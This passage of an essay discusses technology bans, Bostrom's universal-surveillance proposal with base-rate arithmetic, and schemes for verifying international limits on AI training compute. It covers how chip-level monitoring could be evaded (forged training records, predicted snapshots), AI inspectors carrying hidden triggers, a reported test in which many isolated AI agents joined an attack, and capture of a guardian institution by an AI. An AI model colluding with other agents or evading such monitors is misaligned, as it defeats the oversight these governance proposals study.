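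Japan's supposed abandonment of guns is the most famous example, but one of the weakest. The Japanese adopted firearms after 1543 and fought major battles with them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin claimed that they then returned to the sword for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, but historians such as David Howell have since shown that guns remained common. The shoguns restricted gunmaking, but regional lords kept arsenals and farmers shot at animals that raided their crops. War mostly disappeared, and with it the pressure to build better guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly.

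| Case | Gain from a violation | Could others detect one? | Who had the ability | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for the US, larger in Soviet eyes | Poorly | Many states | Nuclear and conventional weapons | At least one vast secret violation |
| Recombinant DNA | Large | Fairly well, in a small field | A few laboratories | Few | Held for months, as intended |
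| Blinding lasers | Small | Yes, from injuries | Several armies | Other weapons | Has held so far |
| Human cloning | Small | Poorly, unless someone announces it | Specialist laboratories | Fertility treatment, adoption | No confirmed violation |
| Japanese firearms | Small in peacetime | Partly | Gunsmiths and lords | Swords | Control without abandonment |
| Mirror life | Small, except for someone who wants destruction | Partly, from orders of unusual chemicals | Nobody yet | Other ways to make mirror molecules | Untested |

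Restraint looks most likely to last where a violator gains little, others would notice, few actors have the ability, and an alternative serves the same purpose. A handful of famous cases cannot prove this, and none has lasted as long as existential security would require. Some of these conditions also matter more than others. Cloning bans seem to have held even though a clinic could probably hide a violation, because hardly anyone wants a clone badly enough. Soviet leaders did want biological weapons, and the lack of inspections let them develop them.

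The number of capable actors matters more the longer a ban has to last. If each actor has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the ban in any year, a ban with five actors has a 61% chance of surviving a century, which is the same chance that a ban with 500 actors has of surviving one year.

### When research labor becomes cheap

AI could quickly increase the number of capable actors. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and less complex to create, so that more people could attempt it. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that an AI model more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed. This effect may be limited, because Zhu's group spent much of its time on difficult chemistry, which AI may speed up less than it speeds up thinking.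 But if a ban holds only because the work is slow, it delays the capability without preventing it permanently.

Cheap research also makes small gains worth pursuing. A government that would never spend a billion dollars on a weapon of doubtful use might spend a million. The apocalyptic residual, meaning people who want destruction for its own sake, wouldn't be deterred by low commercial value or satisfied with a harmless substitute. So far they have mostly lacked the skill, but AI systems could supply it.

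For everyone else, AI should make substitutes easier to find, but some substitutes are also steps toward the forbidden capability. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs without a living cell, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror organism. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he told Ireland he could accept one if nobody ever put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. Someone would have to enforce that condition for as long as mirror ribosomes existed.

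It is harder to predict whether violations would become more visible. Biopreparat needed thousands of scientists, any of whom might defect. A laboratory run mainly by AI systems would have far fewer people who could inform on it, though the systems might refuse the work or report it. More of the research could also take place on computers, where it leaves less physical evidence and the American policy mostly permits it. But AI could also help inspectors compare purchases, publications and laboratory records that no human team could read in full.

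Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of certain mirror-image building blocks of DNA and RNA, which few customers have reason to buy. This can work as long as making the forbidden product requires unusual materials from a few suppliers. If people can eventually make it with ordinary ingredients and common equipment, enforcing the ban will mean monitoring individuals instead of a few suppliers.

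## What would universal surveillance prevent, and at what cost?

Bostrom imagines how far the monitoring of individuals might go in his "High-tech Panopticon," named after an eighteenth-century plan for a prison whose guards could watch every cell. Everyone wears a device around the neck, given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag," with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software infers what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

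If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a rapid-response police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and software check the officers' conduct.

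The system is a response to "easy nukes", dangers in which one person or a small group can cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. Encryption would not hide much, because the tag would record whatever the wearer typed or read on a screen. But the tags would not stop a government that planned an attack itself. They also monitor only people, so if AI systems prepared an attack with nobody present, stopping it would require surveillance of chips and data centers.

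Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he uses, or show that the price will fall that far. For the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the system would cost $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $120 trillion). At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is over $200 trillion, so the share is between 0.5% and 0.6%. In 2019, when he published the figure, the share at market rates was about 1.2%, so his claim was true only at purchasing power parity. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, but not the wages of local officers.

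### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that if the world might ever need such a system, it must start building it before the need is obvious. Construction would take many years, and winning political support would take more time. But a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond. One option is to build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off.

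Bostrom quotes an objection to this from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be a powerful tool for anyone who later wanted to use them against the public, whether from panic, malice or misplaced confidence. Bostrom accepts that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis, and that the protection might be worth some added risk of tyranny anyway.

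His reply assumes that a frightened government would keep the careful system's safeguards. A standby system would also make its first large-scale mistakes during the emergency, because its software would never have monitored a whole population before.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, or 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A detector that catches 99.9% of them misses eight. If it also falsely flags 0.01% of innocent people each year, it flags about 800,000 innocent people, who make up about 99% of everyone flagged. This is called a base-rate problem. It arises because would-be destroyers are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

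The harm depends on what happens to those people. The 800,000 alarms a year come to about 2,200 a day worldwide. A call asking someone to turn toward the camera is a small burden, but prison is a much larger one. Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is the ratio here.

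A second check would reduce false alarms but miss more attackers. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious feed, without names, to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigation. Suppose each citizen has a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person and a 20% chance of recognizing a real plotter. If they judge independently, the panel would forward about 2.8% of the feeds from innocent people and 99.8% of those from plotters. The table compares this with using the detector alone, and with a world in which one country refuses to take part.

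| Arrangement | Would-be destroyers missed | Innocent people reported to the authorities each year |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 8 | 800,000 |
| Detector and citizen panel | 27 | 23,000 |
| Detector alone, but a country with 1% of the world's people refuses | 88 | 792,000 |

The third row shows why Bostrom thinks even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable if a single attack could kill billions. He compares such a state, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Universal surveillance would therefore need a way to make unwilling countries take part.

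Missing eight attackers may be tolerable if each can destroy only one city. If each city held a million people, the attacks would kill 8 million, or 0.1% of humanity. That would be horrifying, but far below Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilization. Without the surveillance system, there could be 8,000 such attacks.

Even if each of the eight people the detector missed had only a 10% chance of ending civilization, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 57%. To have only a 1% chance of missing anyone, the detector could miss no more than about one would-be destroyer in 800,000, compared with one in 1,000 in the example. New would-be destroyers would also keep appearing. About 130 million people are born each year, so at the same rate about 130 of them would become would-be destroyers, and the original detector would miss one about every eight years, indefinitely.

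Proving that a detector was good enough would be very hard. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 1,000 attackers, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. For one in 800,000, they would need about 2.4 million trials. There are too few real attackers to test it on, and actors playing the part might behave differently. The misses would not be independent either, since anyone who found a blind spot could tell others.

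### Evidence from cameras and phone records

The best-measured evidence on whether surveillance prevents harm comes from public cameras. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* summarizes a review of 76 studies, which found a modest effect. The studies compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in areas with and without them. The UK's College of Policing reports an overall reduction of 13%, with a 14% fall in property crime and 20% in drug crime, but no significant change in violent crime. Cameras reduced crime only when staff actively monitored them.

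These comparisons can mislead because comparable areas are hard to find, and because authorities may install cameras in response to rising crime, which makes the cameras look less effective than they are. Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017) reviews seven randomized or natural experiments, which are less prone to such bias. They showed crime reductions of 24 to 28% on public streets and in urban subway stations, but none in parking facilities, where the larger review had found the biggest effect.

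A rapid response also seems to help. In a randomized trial of 38 camera schemes in Newark, New Jersey, police gave some schemes an extra operator and two patrol cars that responded only to incidents seen on those cameras. Violent crime and disorder fell significantly compared with the other schemes, although drug crime did not. This supports Bostrom's combination of watching and interception. But a reduction of 13%, or even 28%, is far below 99.9%, and part of it presumably comes from deterrence, which doesn't work on the apocalyptic residual. Reductions of this size also give little support to Bostrom's suggestion that the Panopticon could nearly eliminate many crimes and so pay for itself, although a camera on every person would record far more than cameras on some streets.

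Mass data collection has a weaker record against terrorism. After the 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the program, though two of its members wrote dissenting statements.

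A later version of the program did little better, producing one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019 (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*). Only two of the fifteen intelligence reports that drew on its records gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

The board was much more positive about a program that collects the contents of messages from selected foreigners abroad. This suggests that agencies learn more by following particular suspects than by keeping records on everyone. But the evidence is limited, because terrorist plots are so rare that even a useful program might have had few to find.

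AI analysis could remove the shortage of people to watch footage, an obstacle that the camera studies reveal. A person is awake for about 5,800 hours a year and a full-time employee works about 2,000, so watching everyone individually would take almost three employees per person. AI could monitor every camera all the time and interpret conversations and actions in addition to lists of phone numbers. Attackers would still be rare, so the base-rate problem would remain. And if one model analyzed every feed, the same trick might fool it everywhere.

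### Evidence of chilled reading

People who know they could be watched may avoid lawful activities. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) reports that nearly two years later, 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programs.

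In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether the surveillance revelations changed what people read on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords from a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles drew 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million after, a drop of 19% (he gives 19.5%).

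A simple average can't separate a sudden shock from a gradual decline, so Penney also fitted a line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

Here β₁ is the original trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013 and β₃ is the change in trend. Views dropped suddenly by over 30%, or by just under 25% when he removed the article on Hamas, whose readership soared during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month and then began falling by about 26,000 each month. With it included, the trend did not change significantly, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one.

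The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises the method but notes that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a slow decline more easily than a sudden one. The equation also doesn't account for the season, and students may read less when summer begins. But both problems should affect other articles too, and views of a presumably "safer" group, about US security forces, fell much less, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*.

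Another study, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, used Google data from 11 countries on 282 search terms that people had rated for sensitivity. According to the abstract on the Living Library, users searched about 5% less for terms they thought might get them in trouble with the US government. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls the change in the United States "small but definite", and a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

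Together the studies make some chilling effect likely, but its size is uncertain. They also measured reactions to news about hidden monitoring, so they can't show how people would behave with a camera around their necks. The effect might be much larger, or it might fade as people got used to the camera.

Bostrom himself worries that people who felt they were always being recorded would become guarded and conventional. That would make it harder for a civilization to notice and correct its mistakes. It could also weaken defenses, because people who develop protection against dangerous pathogens need to read about them.

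### Less intrusive designs

Governments could monitor dangerous materials and laboratories instead of everyone. Bostrom suggests tracking important biological materials and equipment, checking customers' identities, and monitoring scientists while they work in certain laboratories. If a million people had access to those laboratories, the detector in the example would flag about 100 innocent people a year instead of 800,000, and it would monitor them only at work. But this approach can't detect an attacker who uses common materials or builds equipment at home. Current controls also vary between countries, so an attacker can look for the weakest. These controls focus more on samples of microbes than on the information needed to make them.

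Bostrom also mentions requiring tags only for people on a list "of heightened concern". This would leave most people alone but miss any attacker who had never aroused suspicion.

Another approach, structured transparency, limits what the watchers learn. Its strictest form reveals only whether someone has broken a rule. For example, software could compare a DNA order with a secret list of dangerous sequences and report only whether there was a match. The supplier would not see the list, and inspectors would not see harmless orders. Bostrom thinks that cryptography and machine learning might make a surveillance system effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely this is.

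Such a system can't detect a danger that nobody has written a rule for, such as a pathogen unlike any on its list. It also depends on its sensor data being genuine. Hiding the details makes mistakes harder to correct, because a wrongly accused person needs to see the evidence. Bostrom would also require several independent parties to approve the system's operation. This protects against abuse but can slow the response. If five parties must all approve an interception, and each has a 95% chance of answering in time, the police can act in only about 77% of cases.

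Nielsen sets a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today, with many kinds of privacy and the ability to pursue most science. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI because he thinks safe AI works only if good actors build the most powerful systems, while surveillance can also catch bad actors. He also considers surveillance more naturally a monopoly.

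Nielsen is encouraged that existing surveillance systems have so little outside oversight and competition, because that leaves obvious ways to improve them. He is also surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know. Their record is weak evidence about a universal system, as he partly acknowledges, since companies can't arrest people. It would also be difficult to combine competition with monopoly, unless rival organizations checked different parts of the same system.

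He has not designed the system and says that doing so would take extensive further work, so nobody can yet say exactly what it would miss. But in any version, if some places or communications are guaranteed to stay unwatched, the system can't detect an attack prepared entirely within them. If it instead watches everything but is meant to reveal only threats, people's privacy depends on software correctly identifying them.

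## Can computing power be governed, and can AI verify and enforce agreements?

Monitoring data centers would intrude on far fewer people than monitoring everyone. Training an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, meaning computing hardware and the processing it performs. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but they have to manufacture, house, power and cool chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips at the scale efficient AI training requires. Much of the later work on verifying compliance with AI agreements builds on this paper.

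An agreement that permits useful AI cannot rely on counting chips alone, because the same hardware can also be used for harm. Just as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, the same data center can train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into banks, and only the code and data differ. The agreement therefore needs verification of what the chips computed, meaning a way to check that a party is complying without having to trust it.

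Proposed limits usually target the training of the most capable models, because it occupies thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers rules on use, such as requiring a developer to test whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, limits on training come too late, and governments would have to control who runs it. Experiments that make training cheaper might need limits too, since they bring dangerous models within reach of smaller groups. Other dangerous computations are too small for any data-center scheme to detect. Shavit gives the example of a vision model for a terrorist's drone.

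### How an inspector could check a training run

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors watch the factory production lines, count the chips, and follow them through cutting and packaging. If any go missing, the last holder must account for them. When a chip reaches its buyer, its serial number goes into a directory of owners, which must be kept current as owners resell or scrap their chips.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, which are stored across many chips. In the next step, software built into a chip briefly freezes it at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. The chip's owner stores the copy, and the software records a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the copy without revealing it. The moments have to be random because a cheat who could predict them could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

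The owner then has to explain the fingerprints. For every training run, the owner keeps a transcript containing the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Inspectors choose a few stretches between saved versions, repeat only that training, and check whether they get nearly the same result. They do this on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so they never see the owner's data or weights.

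Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. Suppose a forbidden run used n of the world's C chips, and each of those has a chance q of holding an incriminating fingerprint. In simplified form, s inspections catch the run with probability

1 − (1 − nq/C)^s

Shavit imagines 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^25 arithmetic operations, spread over a year, would occupy only about 100 of them. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, inspectors would need to carry out roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. That would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

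The transcript is the weakest part of the scheme. Researchers have forged records that fooled an earlier version of the test, and a government might spend more on a forgery than on the training run itself. Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem but suggests two partial defenses. Owners could commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights the chip will record. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

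Data centers also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit had no straightforward way to distinguish these from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee is much weaker if it covers only the chips an owner chooses to submit. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may also lack the necessary security features.

### Several kinds of check

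Baker and colleagues try to make up for such weaknesses by combining six layers of verification. One is on-chip security, much as Shavit proposed. Network taps would record data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the owner's declarations. Power meters and other sensors would indicate how much computing a data center had done, so that inspectors could check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. The remaining layers rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and espionage.

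If each of the six layers missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, together they would miss only 1.6%. But their failures might not be independent, because a government that controls the staff, the buildings and the chip supplier could defeat several layers at once.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, prefer devices outside the chip. A new on-chip mechanism might need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei, and would take years to reach most of the world's chips. Nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure that nothing was hidden in it. Older factories under joint supervision could make simpler devices for network equipment, perhaps after only several months of concentrated work.

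They conclude that countries cannot verify compliance with rules on data-center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. That conclusion allows for rapid progress in algorithms and for developers who spread training over many small sites. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because armies are unlikely to let rivals examine their weapons.

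This optimism is about systems that nobody has yet built at scale. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect cheaters could get around the hardware layers until research advances much further. The field is also small, and some people worked on several of these proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

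### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these mechanisms in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people until it can be made safely, which they think might take decades.

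Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models, but the ban would rule out new training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

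The chip limit helps enforce the higher threshold more than the lower one. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, as Shavit assumes, 16 of them running at full speed reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore carry out many runs that are supposed to need approval.

Because better algorithms can substitute for chips, the draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because a new idea, unlike a data center that needs a power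 supply, may leave no trace outside a few people's heads. AI systems that can do research would also add to the number of possible violators.

The case for a global treaty is that a narrower one would achieve little. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions an alternative in which the United States keeps its lead without an agreement, through export controls and very strong cybersecurity. That might keep dangerous models from rivals for a while, but it would do nothing to prevent an accident with an American model.

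MIRI's team believed in late 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that it had to come before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, because once such a model existed, controls would also have to cover running models. The hacking results AISI reported in 2026 make it less safe to assume that a treaty signed now could ignore how people use existing models, though they don't show that such a model already exists.

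### What happens as training gets cheaper

All these schemes assume that dangerous training needs many chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main training are worth a further threefold. Together they would amount to ninefold a year. Because the second figure is only informal, the table below uses sixfold, halfway between three and nine, as its faster rate. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need 10^26 / r^t after t years:

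| Years from now | Operations needed at 3-fold a year | H100s needed | Operations needed at 6-fold a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 3,200 for a year | 10^26 | 3,200 for a year |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 13 for a year | 1.3 × 10^22 | One for five months |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | One for 20 days | 1.7 × 10^18 | One for 28 minutes |

These times are based on the chips running at full speed, which real training does not achieve, and on the model fitting in their memory. But they don't account for improvements in the chips.

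A cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft could train the model within five years at the slower rate, or three at the faster rate. More inspectors would be needed too. For a model that needs 10^25 operations now, threefold annual progress would raise the number of inspectors needed from Shavit's 232 to about 6,300 after three years and 56,000 after five, if the chips stayed the same. Inspectors also couldn't ignore ordinary computers, because the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized ones, according to Harack and colleagues.

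Such rates may not last for ten years. The threefold figure is an average of past progress, some of which came in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided a 7.2-fold saving, and nobody knows how many comparable ideas remain. Researchers also need large numbers of chips to develop better methods, so limits on compute would slow the erosion. Some savings may appear only in very large runs, which wouldn't help someone with one chip. Every ability presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, and ten years of sixfold annual progress would mean a sixty-million-fold saving, which might require going below that minimum.

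Progress could also be faster, because AI systems may soon do much of the research and a different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start. A human brain learns on about 20 watts, so the physical minimum power for general intelligence is probably well below what a data center uses. Slower progress would only postpone the problem. Even if efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, the model in the table would fit on 16 chips after about 13 years.

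Governments could still control the largest projects after that. Someone with a million chips could run roughly a million times as many copies of a model as someone with one chip, and could train much better models. Limits on large data centers would therefore still restrain dangers that take an enormous amount of work, such as developing a series of new weapons, but they wouldn't stop a malicious person with a single sufficiently capable model.

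Against that person, compute limits mainly provide time to build defenses such as clean indoor air and better software. The table suggests a delay of three to five years, but it would end at once if somebody stole or published the finished weights, because people can copy them without detection.

Chipmakers could extend the delay by limiting how well consumer chips run AI, an option Harack and colleagues mention. Governments could also fall back on controlling the physical materials an attacker needs. Monitoring every home computer would mean universal surveillance, which Shavit considers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and Scher and colleagues doubt is possible. Compute governance is therefore better suited to getting through the AI transition than to keeping a civilization safe for centuries afterward.

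### Inspectors that keep secrets

Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors can learn sensitive information. Harack and colleagues describe how a neutral data center that both sides build and guard could avoid this. While a country trains or runs a model, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints that bind the country to particular data without revealing them. The country later submits the data to the neutral center. Computers there check that the data match the fingerprints, run the other side's tests and release only the results.

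One form of verification already works on a small scale. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined, who inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. They used confidential computing, a feature of some newer chips that keeps data hidden during processing. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

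Harack also argues that software makes a better inspector than a person, because programmers can write it to keep and transmit nothing beyond the result, whereas people remember what they see. Both sides can also check the code "down to the byte". But that check is enough only for ordinary programs, such as a short one that adds up operations and compares the total with 10^24. Deciding whether a research project is a step toward superintelligence takes judgment, so an automated inspector would need an AI model. Both countries could confirm that every byte of that model was unchanged and still not know whether a hidden trigger made it overlook one side's violations, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will behave.

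It would be safer to write rules that simple programs can check, and to use AI models only to choose cases for people to examine. This would also help with disputes over what the rules mean. If an inspector reports only that a country broke a rule, the report doesn't show whether the country cheated, the software failed, or the two sides understood the rule differently. The parties need an agreed way to reveal more when a result is contested, even though that gives up some secrecy. They should also treat the first result as provisional, because a false accusation between nuclear powers could do damage that a later correction would not repair.

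Tests of AI models may need to be secret, because a country that knows them in advance can build a model that passes them and still does what the rule was meant to prevent. Some tests also contain dangerous knowledge, such as questions about biological weapons. But if a test is secret, the other side can't confirm that it isn't being used to spy. Harack and colleagues suggest developing tests to check the tests, though they accept that these may never be perfect. Even if a test gives only yes-or-no answers, a thousand of them can reveal a thousand bits of information, so the neutral center would have to limit how many questions each side could ask.

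### Monitors built by both sides

Two rivals could train one AI inspector together. Each could examine the training data and methods, which would make it harder for the other to insert a hidden loyalty. But each would also have an opportunity to insert one, and any flaw that both missed would affect every inspection. If they later disagreed about how to correct the inspector, either could keep a faulty version in place by refusing to approve a change. They would need to agree in advance on a fallback, such as returning to human inspections until they agree on a replacement.

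Each country could instead build its own AI inspector and compare results with the others. A disagreement would prompt people to investigate, although each country might just defend its own system's interpretation of the treaty. Agreement would be reassuring only if the inspectors were unlikely to make the same mistake. Models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots, and they might also cooperate with each other. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had joined an attack during a test. Several AI monitors may therefore not be independent checks.

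A power meter, a simple program and a human inspector are less likely to fail together than three AI models, which is why Baker and colleagues' layers are valuable. Adding more copies of an AI monitor would not have the same effect.

### Commitments that carry themselves out

The "treaty bot" that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would also enforce the terms. One version of Shavit's scheme includes a modest form of automatic enforcement. After recording a fingerprint, a chip sends it to a central server and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. This makes evasion difficult, but a server failure could stop every chip that depends on it. Whoever controls the server could also stop those chips deliberately, which would give that side a powerful weapon in a crisis.

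Automatic rules also have to deal with cases that their writers did not foresee. A country might report one long training run as many short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights. But many ordinary users adapt existing models to new purposes, so the rule would need an exception, which a cheat could try to exploit. In such cases, a human court can consider what the rule was for. An AI judge could try to do the same, but the two sides would then have to trust its judgment on the questions that divide them.

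Even very accurate software would make frequent mistakes. If an enforcer checked 1,000 data centers every day and made one false accusation in 100,000 checks, it would wrongly punish three or four data centers a year. A pause of a few hours, followed by an appeal, might be acceptable in those cases, but destroying the chips would not be, and an automatic military response would be far worse.

Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. This protects against errors and against an enforcer that secretly favors one side or helps a faction seize power. But if the accused country is one of those parties, it can veto its own punishment. A reasonable compromise is for the system to impose short, reversible pauses automatically and for people to decide on anything more serious.

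In a treaty between great powers, an automated enforcer is more useful for warning of violations than for stopping them, because it could not compel a power that was willing to disconnect it. It could at least make the disconnection obvious, and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Other countries would then have some warning, but they would have to respond by the usual means, including deterrence.

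### What governments have agreed

The agreements governments announced in autumn 2026 are far more modest. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The Associated Press wrote that the companies had agreed to "self-police".

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in the White House's use of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The two governments planned another exchange for November. In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share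 methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

An incident channel depends on each country knowing about its own incidents and choosing to report them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

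Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety measures. That agreement is unconfirmed, and a shared phrase like "minimum guardrails" would fall far short of a limit that inspectors could check.

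Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centers in other countries. Exporters need licenses to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but companies based in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures.

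Export controls give governments a reason to track chips, and tracking them is the first step toward Shavit's registry. But China has little reason to trust a list that the United States keeps in order to deny it chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could eventually replace some of these controls. If American officials could confirm that a Chinese data center was doing only permitted work, they could let companies sell it chips, which would give China a reason to admit inspectors.

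## What stops the guardians from seizing or abusing power?

An institution powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe may also be able to cause one. It could be captured, meaning that a small group or an AI system could turn its powers to their own ends. If a guardian could search any laboratory, halt any data center and defeat any army that resisted, whoever captured it could use the same powers to rule the world.

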